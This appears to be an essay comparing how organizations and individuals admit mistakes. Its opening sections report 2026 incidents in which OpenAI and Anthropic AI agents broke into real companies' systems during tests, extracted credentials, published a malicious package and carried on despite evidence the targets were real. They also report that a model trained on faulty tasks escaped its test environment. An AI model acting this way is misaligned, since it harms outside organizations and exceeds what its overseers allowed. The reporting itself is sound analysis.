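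The agreement excluded the question of how OpenAI's staff had behaved. The researchers did not assess the company's own investigation, safeguards or planned remedies, and did not see its report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source on why its staff let the June run continue.

According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a full investigation should trace the misbehavior to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. It thought a narrower inquiry could still give the public basic facts sooner, and the six-day investigation did that. But one reader objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted AI companies to give investigators the same kind of access as the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

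METR had wanted such investigations to examine whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded this. About a week after the report appeared, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki and a number of other sites.

### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, suspended all its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified three break-ins by the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

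All three incidents happened in tests run with an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude Opus 4.7 entered a real company's systems, extracted login credentials and gained access to a database that held several hundred rows of real data. It found evidence that the target was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

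Anthropic disclosed its incidents voluntarily, though only after a competitor's scandal. Its report describes in detail what each model did. Anthropic said that both it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking internet connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers study failures without looking for someone to blame. But it also listed four differences between its case and OpenAI's, all in its own favor. One was that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in what the model is inclined to do.

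A month later, Anthropic changed that diagnosis. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in Anthropic's models. One was motivated reasoning, as the models seemed to interpret evidence that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, or willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in documents about earlier models, so it could have given them more weight in July.

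An incident in the UK may have contributed to the change. On August 4, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection could not explain the incident.

In the August post, Anthropic also admitted mistakes nobody had asked about. It trains its models partly on practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a model that learns to cheat on them may learn to cheat elsewhere. In the spring of 2026, the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model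 might learn to hide what it is really doing.

To test whether such flaws could cause incidents like the ones in July, Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty tasks. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that this kind of training can cause such behavior, but not that it caused the July incidents. The result also reflected well on Anthropic, which cited its own checks on training as a major reason its released models were safer.

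### The incident that Anthropic missed

On September 9 Anthropic announced a fourth break-in, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed a set of test records in July and noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). It then extended the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

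Anthropic attributed the omission to haste. Pressure to disclose quickly had cut short its early analysis, so it had used Claude to find the relevant records. It conceded that it had trusted Claude's answer only because Claude said it believed the answer. This was an unusually frank admission, since the company sells Claude partly for work of this kind. It also shows that promptness and completeness, both part of candor, can conflict. Anthropic had partly allowed for this in July by promising to update its account if any details changed.

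The timing of the correction is less impressive. Anthropic found the January incident in August, but its long post about its incidents on August 31 mentioned only the first three and the British one. It may have been waiting until it had told those affected or finished the wider search. Still, readers of that post would have thought the July list was complete when Anthropic knew it wasn't.

Anthropic gave METR wider access than OpenAI had. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported an initial eight-week agreement, which both sides could extend. It covered records from outside the period of the incidents and conversations with employees, who had permission to share confidential information, so METR could at least ask what staff knew and when. In the OpenAI case, METR had some but not full access to company data, according to Mint's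 *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

### Incidents that others made public

OpenAI chose not to disclose the German wiki incident until Reuters reported it. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) gives OpenAI's defense, which was that there is no clear standard for reporting such events. That is a fair description of the rules, and a lab that announced every small trespass by an agent might make the serious ones harder to notice. But even without a standard, OpenAI could have told the wiki's owners, and it could have mentioned the case in August, when it was publicly explaining how its agents had got out of control.

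The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse in the Medicare case. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, 10 to 40 days later. It had told Hugging Face on the same day it connected its agents to the break-in there. It may have moved faster in that case because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit, whereas the Australian government presumably was not looking for one.

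Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that it had an incident during a test in May. The confirmation came as much as four months after the incident, but it is unclear how much of that was a delay in disclosure, because the date Google noticed the incident is not known.

### Detail, cause and remedy

In these cases, labs did not always give more detail when they volunteered an admission than when an exposure forced one. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face gives a dated sequence of OpenAI's own missed warnings. Hugging Face had its own logs and had published its findings four weeks before the full report, so OpenAI could not easily have left out much of what happened there. Anthropic volunteered its July report, which is precise about the models but gives fewer dates for Anthropic's own conduct. The organizations that Claude entered remain unnamed, so readers cannot compare their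 records with Anthropic's. The disclosures about the German wiki and the Google test give the least detail. In both cases a journalist had the story, but no victim had published a technical account.

Both labs criticized their systems more readily than particular decisions by their staff. Their first explanations were also more comfortable for them than the later ones. Anthropic began with a faulty connection, which is easier to repair than a model's inclinations, and revised its account after more searching and the British report. OpenAI began with models "hyperfocused" on a test and, after its own investigation, added that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before. The independent researchers improved the explanation of the agents' motives but could not check the explanation of the staff's conduct.

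Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training. It asked testing partners to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, state plainly which systems are off limits, and watch the model as it works. It also asked them to make sure each task is solvable, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to succeed. OpenAI had seen the same problem. Of the tasks its agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI locked away the main model responsible, delayed its largest training run and promised to reward models that recognize a broken task and stop.

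OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the company had improved its monitoring by studying this incident, and a new attack might look different.

On June 27 an alert worked but the staff let the test continue, so better alerts alone would not have been enough. OpenAI has addressed this with a new rule for its most severe alerts, which requires responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule had been in force in June and OpenAI had classed that alert as severe, the on-call staff would have had to pause the run two weeks before the attack.

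## Why organizations and individuals differ in candor

On one day, OpenAI published two versions of the same concession about the Hugging Face attack, one with "could have" and the other with "should have". One person would rarely do this, but a company can because several people draft, review and approve what it publishes. An admission's candor therefore depends partly on who makes it and who had to approve the wording.

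### When a statement is the group's own

In *Group Assertion* (2017), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes two ways a group can assert something. All the members can act together, as when stranded tourists spell out a call for help in the sand. Far more often, a spokesperson with the proper authority speaks for the group. A vote or a contract can give someone that authority, and so can the silence of the other members. Lackey imagines a protester, Mary, who tells reporters what her fellow protesters object to. On the first day, Mary is only giving her own view of what the group thinks. If she keeps doing this and nobody objects, at some point she begins to speak for the group.

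Kirk Ludwig, another philosopher, argued that both the group and its audience must accept a spokesperson, much as people must accept banknotes for them to be money. Lackey disagrees. She describes a police chief who has the sole power to appoint a spokesperson and chooses a woman, in a community so sexist that neither the officers nor the public will listen to her. Lackey thinks the woman still speaks for the department, because the rules gave her the authority.

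Lackey's paper became a chapter of her 2021 book. In *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of that book, Dunn explains why Lackey treats speaking differently from believing. People can authorize someone else to speak for them, but not to believe something for them. An organization can therefore admit an error that hardly any of its staff believe it made, and its staff can all recognize an error that it has never admitted.

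By this test, Altman's "wrong side of history" remark was his own assertion, not OpenAI's, and Thiergart's dissent was her own, even though MIRI printed it in an official update.

### Whether a group can apologize

An apology is harder to delegate than a statement of fact. In his 2008 book *I Was Wrong*, the philosopher Nick Smith describes the conditions for what he calls a "categorical" apology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his the strictest account of apologies between people and counts twelve conditions in it, including a corroborated record of the facts and an acceptance of blame, as distinct from an expression of sympathy. According to a review of the book, Smith thinks that groups can make categorical apologies in exceptional cases, but that these "are even more uncommon than individual categorical apologies".

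One difficulty is establishing the facts when many people acted and none of them saw everything. Smith gives the example of a philosophy department that apologizes for failing to address concerns about gender equality, without saying what its members did or neglected to do. Remorse is another difficulty, because it is a feeling and organizations do not have feelings in any ordinary sense.

Lackey's account of spokespeople suggests a partial reply. A group can authorize someone to state the facts, accept blame and promise to change, which covers much of what Smith asks for. It cannot authorize anyone to feel remorse on its behalf, but donors and customers may not need that. Someone who waited months for a late grant payment probably cares more about the money and the new payment system than about whether anyone feels remorse. People who trusted an organization and feel betrayed often want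 to know that somebody is sorry, so the reply works less well for them.

Some organizations deal with this by adding a personal statement to the official one. On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours expresses regret for promoting FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and follows this with a message from Brenton Mayer, then its interim chief executive, who wrote that he personally had found the news reports "jarring and disorienting".

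### How an organization's text takes shape

*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how Effective Ventures responded to the collapse of FTX and why it said so little about FTX. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of CEA, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects, consisted of two charities, one British and one American. It had accepted money from FTX, and two of its trustees also held positions at FTX's foundation. Zach Robinson became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, two months after the collapse.

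Effective Ventures at first required staff and trustees to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. In February 2023, it narrowed the rule to statements about its own legal structure and its relationship with FTX, and gave staff some pre-approved wording. Two boards and later two chief executives made these decisions. Robinson writes that none of the decisions had a single reason, because no single person made them. This matters for candor because an admission of error should give a cause, and people who backed the same decision for different reasons may have no common cause to report.

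In her book, Lackey describes a department that agrees on whom to hire, although half its members want the department to thrive and the other half want to ruin it. She argues that such a department has no belief as a group about who the best candidate is. Dunn objects that the same reasoning would apply to advisers who all think a foreign country is stable, some because of its economy and others because of its politics, and that few groups would then believe anything. Whoever is right, an organization can truthfully say it regrets a decision while its members disagree about what was wrong with it.

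Lawyers had the most influence on what Effective Ventures said. They repeatedly and strongly advised that public statements were risky, because the people running FTX's bankruptcy might sue to recover money and use anything staff said. British law also protects fewer communications between lawyers and clients than American law, so sharing legal advice between the group's British and American charities could expose that advice. Staff who pressed the lawyers for their reasons often found that the advice was broader than necessary, but few people had time to do this. The group's projects also shared the legal risk, so if one of them spoke about FTX, it exposed others that had nothing to gain from discussing it.

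Confidentiality also limited what Effective Ventures published about the investigation. The organization hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. This and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. Effective Ventures published the conclusion but not the details, which it said could reveal what people had told the investigators in confidence and give up its legal protections. The conclusion does not rule out that people there had good reason to distrust the person who committed the fraud.

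When people leave, they take their knowledge with them. Two trustees planned to explain the communications policy in public but resigned first. Robinson meant to finish their drafts but prioritized other work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) warns that its mistakes page may omit errors from its early years, when none of its current staff were there. It also promised a detailed review of the Pareto Fellowship, a 2016 program for promising students and people early in their careers, after some applicants said the interviews had made them deeply uncomfortable. The people who ran the fellowship had already left when CEA promised this. CEA never delivered the review and now thinks writing one would not be worth the effort.

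Sometimes an organization's staff never agreed on a position, so nobody has the authority to say that the position was wrong. By early 2023, 80,000 Hours had put off deciding which views belonged to the organization and which only to an article's author, even though its staff disagreed more as it grew. CEA made the opposite mistake in 2018, when it published a handbook that presented the views of some of its staff as those of the whole effective altruism movement.

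### What organizations do better

Organizations also have advantages over individuals, because they keep records that several people can check, and some require staff to look for errors. In 2020, 80,000 Hours learned that at least one person had filled in a web form for advice about working on China and wrongly concluded that the organization had rejected them for its main advising program. It traced the problem to a 2017 arrangement with a contractor, counted about 200 responses to the form, and found around five other forms that nobody was carefully monitoring.

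A procedure can also lead someone to admit a personal error. Peter Hartree, who ran technology at 80,000 Hours, wrote a review of the decision to remove the newsletter sign-up box from its homepage. He concluded that he had been overconfident that the box attracted only weak subscribers, and that he should have analyzed the figures more thoroughly. 80,000 Hours published his conclusion under his name. Someone who had simply been blamed would probably have been less forthcoming.

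Successors have less reason to defend their predecessors' decisions. When CEA called some of its 2016 conference marketing dishonest, it added that the staff responsible no longer worked there. Robinson is similarly blunt about Effective Ventures before his time there, calling it "a clear mistake" that some of its projects spent money in 2022 that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. He adds that in mid-2022 Effective Ventures had only one in-house lawyer, who had just started, and none in the United States.

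He is less definite about the communications policy, which stayed in force while he was in charge. He lists several misjudgments, such as repeatedly underestimating how long the legal proceedings would last and not explaining the policy clearly enough in public. But he is very unsure whether having a strict policy was a mistake, because it may have protected people from undeserved lawsuits. His uncertainty is reasonable, but his judgments are still firmest about decisions he did not make, as with Karnofsky and Anthropic's 2023 pledge. Successors are freer to condemn an old decision, but they usually know less about the reasons for it.

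### Accounts of the FTX collapse

Individuals don't need a committee's approval to admit an error, but they have their own reasons to keep quiet, including pride and the risk to their careers. The statements about FTX show both kinds of restraint.

80,000 Hours had presented Bankman-Fried as a good example of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. It has kept his old profile and a podcast interview online with notes about the collapse, and says it has updated how it vets such stories. It does not say on its mistakes page whether its staff had heard anything against him before they published the profile. CEA's own mistakes page covers FTX in much less detail. CEA writes that the collapse caused enormous harm and made CEA reflect on its principles, then reports the Mintz finding. It names no error of its own there, although the same page has entries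 about an unread inbox and a broken web form.

Rebecca Kagan, a trustee of the American charity, resigned in 2023. In *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, the charity attributed this to her disagreements with the boards' strategy "during the past few months" and said that she planned to share more of her thoughts. About a year later, in *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), she wrote that she had decided against a full account because it would be very hard on her and, she believed, would make no difference. She did say that she disagreed with what the leaders had done before the collapse as well as after it. The charity's notice had left out her disagreements about the earlier period. She claimed that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him as a good person, and she called for an outside investigation with public results.

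Kagan was franker than the charity about how serious the disagreement was. But she gave no names or dates, so readers cannot check her claims, and she was describing other people's errors, not her own. In his later account, Robinson listed disagreements with the board and with the movement's leaders among the reasons trustees had left, without saying who had disagreed or about what.

Robinson did not think a public investigation would work. The people with unpublished information had legal and reputational reasons not to cooperate, he argued, and an investigator who promised them anonymity could not publish enough detail to restore trust. Some readers of Kagan's post had also doubted the value of an investigation. One argued that rumors are a poor way to detect fraud, so finding out which leaders had heard which rumors would prevent nothing. Another reader replied that "rumor" was misleading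 because people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had reported serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. This reader also wanted to know whether any leader had thought him untrustworthy and backed him anyway, since that would be a reason not to trust that leader again. The first reader may be right that an investigation would not help catch the next fraud, but it would be more useful for judging the people who still run these organizations.

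William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, was a trustee of the British charity and an adviser to FTX's foundation. Robinson reports that MacAskill tried many times to publish something about FTX, and that Effective Ventures' lawyers strongly advised the charity not to allow it. According to a commenter on Kagan's post, he did not speak fully about FTX until April 2024, about 17 months after the collapse. Robinson thinks that people who hired their own lawyers would probably have received the same advice, though they might have weighed it differently. His silence is weak evidence about his own candor, because as a trustee he was bound by a policy that he could not change alone.

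### Epoch AI and the mathematicians

In another case, an organization and its staff explained the same error in public, which allows a closer comparison. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that developers could not train on them. On December 20, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done well on the test, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

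In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch AI had hidden OpenAI's funding from many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied in the comments, where a reader also quoted answers that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had given on Reddit. Epoch's explanation as an organization is *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

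| | Staff in online comments | Epoch AI's official statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | "We made a mistake", and Epoch should have negotiated harder | Epoch had not communicated clearly enough |
| Limits in the contract | It stopped Epoch from disclosing the funder and OpenAI's access to the problems | Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was paying |
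| What OpenAI had | A large fraction of the problems and solutions | Ownership of the 300 problems it had commissioned, with the solutions to all except a set of 50 |
| The problems held back | Besiroglu said OpenAI had not seen them, and Glazer said Epoch was still developing them | Epoch was still finalizing them, and OpenAI would get the problems but not the solutions |
| Training on the problems | OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally | Not mentioned |

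Besiroglu admitted fault more frankly. He also volunteered that the agreement about training was only verbal, and readers immediately focused on this. One urged Epoch to get it in writing. Another, who had contributed problems, was not sure this would help much, because people outside OpenAI might be unable to check whether it had kept its word.

The official statement is better on the facts, including one that counts against Epoch. Besiroglu had stressed that the contract restricted what Epoch could disclose, though he admitted that Epoch had told some mathematicians, but not others, about funding from an AI lab. The official statement makes clear that Epoch could have told all of them. Besiroglu also described the held-back problems too favorably. His comments contained a direct admission, but readers needed the official statement to learn what OpenAI owned and could see.

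A third Epoch employee showed how little an individual's assurance can bind an organization. When asked whether Epoch would share its next benchmark with AI companies, he guessed that it would keep the benchmark private as far as was feasible, but said he was "not making a public commitment on behalf of Epoch". In Lackey's terms, he was speaking only for himself. He was honest, but the mathematicians got only a prediction, which they could not hold Epoch to.

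### One writer's list of mistakes

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, keeps a page called *Mistakes* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with 57 numbered entries dating back to 2013. He includes cases where he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post and someone convinced him of it. He leaves out small slips and failed predictions.

Alexander's exclusion of predictions from his list of mistakes is defensible. Someone who gives each of many events a 60 percent chance should be wrong about 40 percent of them, so a single failed prediction is not a mistake. Alexander makes this point himself about fluvoxamine, a drug he had thought more likely than not to treat COVID, though he lists the case anyway. A forecaster's whole record is a fairer test, and he has graded some of his predictions in separate posts. GiveWell lists its failed fundraising forecast, but donors may have acted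 on it, which gives an organization a better reason than a blogger has to treat a bad prediction as an error.

Alexander lists a mistake only if someone convinces him of it, so he has more control over his list than any one person has over an organization's page. In a 2021 post, he accused US drug regulators of causing thousands of deaths by delaying a nutritional treatment for babies by about 20 years. He later put the delay at about 5 years and said he could be confident of only a few dozen deaths. He still thought the delay was outrageous, and he notes on the list that readers he trusts believe he made more of a mistake than he admits. Organizations seldom record such disagreement on their mistakes pages.

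Alexander has also withdrawn an apology. In June 2022, he apologized to Michael Shellenberger, a candidate for governor of California, for misdescribing his views on drug treatment and mental illness. A year later, after reading Shellenberger's book, he decided that his original description had been right and the apology had been a mistake. He may well be right about Shellenberger, but he made both decisions alone. An organization would find it hard to withdraw an apology because several people would have to agree to reopen a settled dispute.

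He is often franker than the organizations about how an error happened, and he admits when he does not know. He had denied that Ritalin raises the risk of Parkinson's disease. After learning that it might, he wrote that he could not retrace why he had thought it safe. An organization with good records might have been able to find the reason. His newest entry also concerns FTX. While defending effective altruism, he had doubted that its failures, chiefly Bankman-Fried, canceled out the good of saving even one life. A friend persuaded him that this was an unfair exaggeration, because the fraud had destroyed $5 billion to $10 billion in value and damaged trust. He retracted the sentence in December 2023.

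He had added nothing more by November 2025. It seems more likely that he had stopped updating the list than that he had made no major error in two years. 80,000 Hours and CEA at least put notices on their pages when they stopped updating them.

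## What an admission costs organizations and individuals

Scott Alexander could retract his sentence about FTX without putting anyone else's job at risk. When an organization retracts something, its donors, staff, lawyers and competitors may all react, often in ways that harm people who didn't make the mistake. Researchers have measured some of these reactions, mainly among shareholders, hospital patients, scientists and students in experiments. These groups differ from the people who fund, join or regulate safety nonprofits and AI labs, so some findings apply better than others.

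### Who pays

| Where the cost arises | Who bears most of it | If those responsible have left |
|---|---|---|
| Donors or investors | The organization, and the people its programs serve | Successors have to win the money back |
| Staff | The organization, and colleagues who leave or lose their jobs | Remaining staff have to defend decisions they did not make |
| Lawsuits and regulators | The organization, and sometimes its officers | The organization still owes the money |
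| Press | The organization, and whoever signed | Reporters question the current chief executive |
| Rivals | The organization, and sometimes the whole industry | No change |
| Career and standing | The people who signed or whom readers can identify | Former staff may escape notice |

An organization keeps its legal and financial liabilities when its leaders leave. At Effective Ventures, a chief executive who arrived after FTX collapsed had to deal with the legal consequences. The staff responsible for CEA's dishonest conference marketing in 2016 had left by the time CEA admitted it, so the admission probably did them no harm. Turnover makes an admission easier to write, but it also leaves the consequences to people who did nothing wrong, including donors whose gifts pay for the lawyers.

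Whoever signs an admission bears some of the consequences. According to *Crisis leadership*, which pools research on more than 30 crises, the chief executive should step in when a company has to revise its earlier statements or when people question its integrity. Signing is also riskiest at those times. When Altman apologized for OpenAI's exit papers, he risked his own credibility as well as the company's.

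A company's disgrace can hurt its rivals as well as help them. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015) examined how investors reacted to 84 cases of financial misconduct, using a sample of 725 firms, and concluded that investors place some of the blame on other firms in the industry. How much depends, among other things, on how well investors know the guilty firm and how well governed they think the others are. The study covered misconduct rather than voluntary admissions, but the public knows only a few AI labs and may well judge them together. That gives each lab a reason to explain how it differs from the one in trouble, as Anthropic did when it listed four differences between its own break-ins and OpenAI's.

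### Investors, customers and donors

In 2004 Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens studied how companies explained their performance in annual reports. Companies that took responsibility for poor results had higher share prices a year later, according to The Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. Lee thought this was because accepting blame makes managers seem more in control, since managers who caused a problem can presumably fix it.

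But companies chose their own explanations, so the wording may not have caused the difference. *The Blame Game* (2014) raises the possibility that executives who habitually blame others are worse at solving problems, so their companies do worse later and share prices sink as investors gradually notice. On that view, accepting blame is a sign of good management, and a badly run company that copied the wording would gain nothing. Companies may also find it easier to accept blame for problems they have nearly solved. Accepting blame is uncommon, and Tiedens told *CFO*, a magazine for finance executives, that many of them struggle to consider that they contributed to poor results.

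An experiment described by Emory University (2004) avoids self-selection because the researchers decided who read which explanation. Participants saw the same bad results from a company that blamed an earthquake. Some learned that the epicenter was next to the company's stores, others that it was far away. The excuse helped when it was plausible and could backfire when it was not. With AI labs, though, outsiders often cannot tell at first whether an excuse is plausible. For example, Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins sounded reasonable until the company revised it.

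Researchers who study public relations call it "stealing thunder" when an organization announces bad news before the media do. The tactic seems to help some organizations more than others. In *Softening the blow* (2014), companies without a good reputation suffered considerably less if they broke the news themselves, but for companies with a good reputation it made no difference who broke it. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that the tactic worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of cases from Western and non-Western cultures in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well in every culture.

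If these results hold for charities, volunteering an error protects a well-regarded safety nonprofit less than it would protect a distrusted company. The nonprofit's readers may also be unusually alert to persuasion. Some people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have spent years discussing whether organizations use candor to look good. In these communities, an admission that reads like public relations could do more harm than the consumer experiments suggest.

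Safety nonprofits also depend on a small number of large donors, who often know about an error before the public does, as CEA's main funders did with EA Grants. A public admission may therefore cost an organization little of their funding, though it might still discourage smaller donors. Any loss is also hard to detect in the accounts, as MIRI's finances after 2020 show. A listed company such as Anthropic is closer to the firms that Lee and her colleagues studied, because thousands of outside investors set its share price each day.

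### Lawsuits and the fear of them

Lawyers often advise silence, while public relations specialists usually advise quick and full disclosure, a tension that *How to tell the crisis* describes as well established. Admitting a mistake carries legal risk because US courts generally let one side in a lawsuit use the other side's own statements as evidence. But federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence. An organization therefore takes less legal risk by fixing its procedures than by admitting fault. This may help explain why incident reports are often more definite about remedies than about blame.

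Many US states have tried to remove the risk for doctors with laws that stop patients from using a medical practitioner's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. According to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, Ho and Liu studied 36 states with these laws. Payments to patients were $32,342, or 13 percent, lower in states with such a law. These laws cover medicine, so they would not protect an AI lab that apologized for a break-in.

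In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began looking for its own medical errors, telling patients about them in full and offering compensation when it was at fault. Before that, it had sent every claim to defense lawyers, who advised whether to settle or go to trial, according to *University of Michigan's medical error policy effectively cut costs, study finds*. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before and after the change, covering 1995 to 2007. New claims, lawsuits per month, the time taken to resolve a claim and costs all fell, according to I.M. Matters' *Disclosing medical errors does not increase malpractice claims* (2010).

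The study is good evidence that the program did not cause the flood of lawsuits that lawyers might have predicted. It is weaker evidence that the program caused the decline, because the researchers compared one health system with its own past, and other things changed in those twelve years. One of the researchers, Richard Boothman, was also the system's chief risk officer. A veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, had success with a similar program, according to Goldenberg, Briones and colleagues. Both programs combined disclosure with an offer of money, so their results do not show what happens when an organization admits fault without offering money.

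Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 meant to make hospitals disclose more errors, and the results were less encouraging. According to research on the law summarized in *Breaking the Silence*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia, the number of claims per thousand admissions did not change, but claims that followed a disclosure settled for much more than others, especially for severe injuries. Disclosure may have raised the settlements, or hospitals may have disclosed the errors they had the least chance of defending, which would have been expensive anyway.

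Professionals seem to fear being sued, whatever the real risk. In a Malaysian survey, *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, most doctors said they would disclose errors if the patient was unlikely to sue. The paper cites an Iranian study in which 52 percent of patients said that hearing about an error would make them less likely to sue, yet about half the doctors still thought a lawsuit possible. *Public preferences and attitudes towards the disclosure of medical errors* reports another Iranian survey, of 1,062 people, in which respondents thought a formal complaint less likely if the doctor responsible told them about an error than if a different doctor did, with the odds differing by a factor of nearly three. All of these people were describing what they would do, and an injured patient might act differently.

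The hospital evidence applies best to cases with an identifiable victim whose loss someone can estimate, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's intrusion into three companies. It applies poorly to a broken safety promise, because the people who relied on the promise may have no legal claim and nobody knows what their disappointment is worth. It is also of little use for understanding Effective Ventures, whose lawyers worried about an attempt to recover money that FTX had given it. A frank apology would not have removed that claim, and offering to settle it might have cost more than staying silent.

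The law can make an admission more expensive, but a listed company such as Anthropic also takes a legal risk by staying silent, because investors can sue over omissions. Admitting a mistake can therefore be the safer choice.

### Scientists who say they were wrong

Scientists admit errors individually and in public, which makes them easier to study than staff at an AI lab. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding. Half imagined that the finding was their own, and half that it was someone else's. In each group, some read that the original scientist had written online that he or she seemed to have been wrong, and others that the scientist still believed in the effect. Participants then rated the damage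 to the scientist's reputation from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

| | Scientist admits error | Scientist stands by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Judging someone else | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| Predicting others' judgment of oneself | 2.85 | 2.90 |

People judged other scientists a little less harshly when those scientists admitted the error. Admitting it most improved opinions of the original finding, including whether the scientist had used questionable methods. The effect on whether people would want to work with the scientist was too small to be reliable. People who imagined their own finding failing expected much more damage, and expected an admission to make almost no difference.

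Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate how much being wrong harms their reputations. They may be right, but the study compared one group's predictions of what others would think with another group's reports of what they themselves would think, and people may describe themselves as more forgiving than they are. The sample was mainly psychologists, many of them recruited through Twitter, where people who favored replication may have been more active. Fetterman and Sassenberg acknowledged these limits. The study also had no comparison group that read about a scientist who had said nothing. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites a survey of the US public as a sign that scientists' worries about failed replications may be well founded. That survey concerned the harm from the failure itself, so it doesn't contradict the finding that an admission helps afterwards.

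*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined how retracting a paper affected citations to its authors' earlier work. It covered 667 retracted papers and compared 45,039 earlier papers by the same authors with papers from the same field and year that had gained citations at the same rate. When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to each earlier paper fell by 4.7 percent in the first two years and by 12.5 percent after five or more. When the authors had reported the error themselves, there was no detectable loss.

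Faulty papers lost more than 80 percent of their citations whether or not the error was self-reported, but self-reporting seems to have protected the rest of the author's work. Only 21.9 percent of the retractions in the database were self-reported, and Lu and colleagues warned that these errors may have been more innocent or easier to explain. A scientist who mislabeled a sample has less reason to hide it than one who invented data. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of self-reporting from the difference between honest mistakes and fraud.

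Later work suggests that a formal retraction reduces citations more than being wrong does. According to *Self-correction in science*, retraction cuts a paper's annual citations by more than half, while a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if any. Scientists who fear that a failed replication will ruin them may therefore have more reason to fear a retraction.

These results fit the research retrospectives at Redwood and Google DeepMind fairly well, because Ziegler and Nanda were addressing other researchers about experiments. They fit staff at an AI lab less well. If a researcher publishes an honest account of a lab's failure, other scientists may welcome it, but the employer may still fire the researcher or treat the account as a breach of a confidentiality agreement. Kagan, as a trustee, had no single finding to withdraw. Journals can attach retraction notices to scientific papers,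 but nothing similar exists for policy advice or management decisions, so someone who gets them wrong can often wait for people to forget.

### Incompetence and dishonesty

An apology expresses regret but also confirms guilt, and people weigh the two differently depending on what went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a job interview with an accountant. The recruiter said that the accountant had reportedly filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologized and took responsibility, or denied it and blamed office politics.

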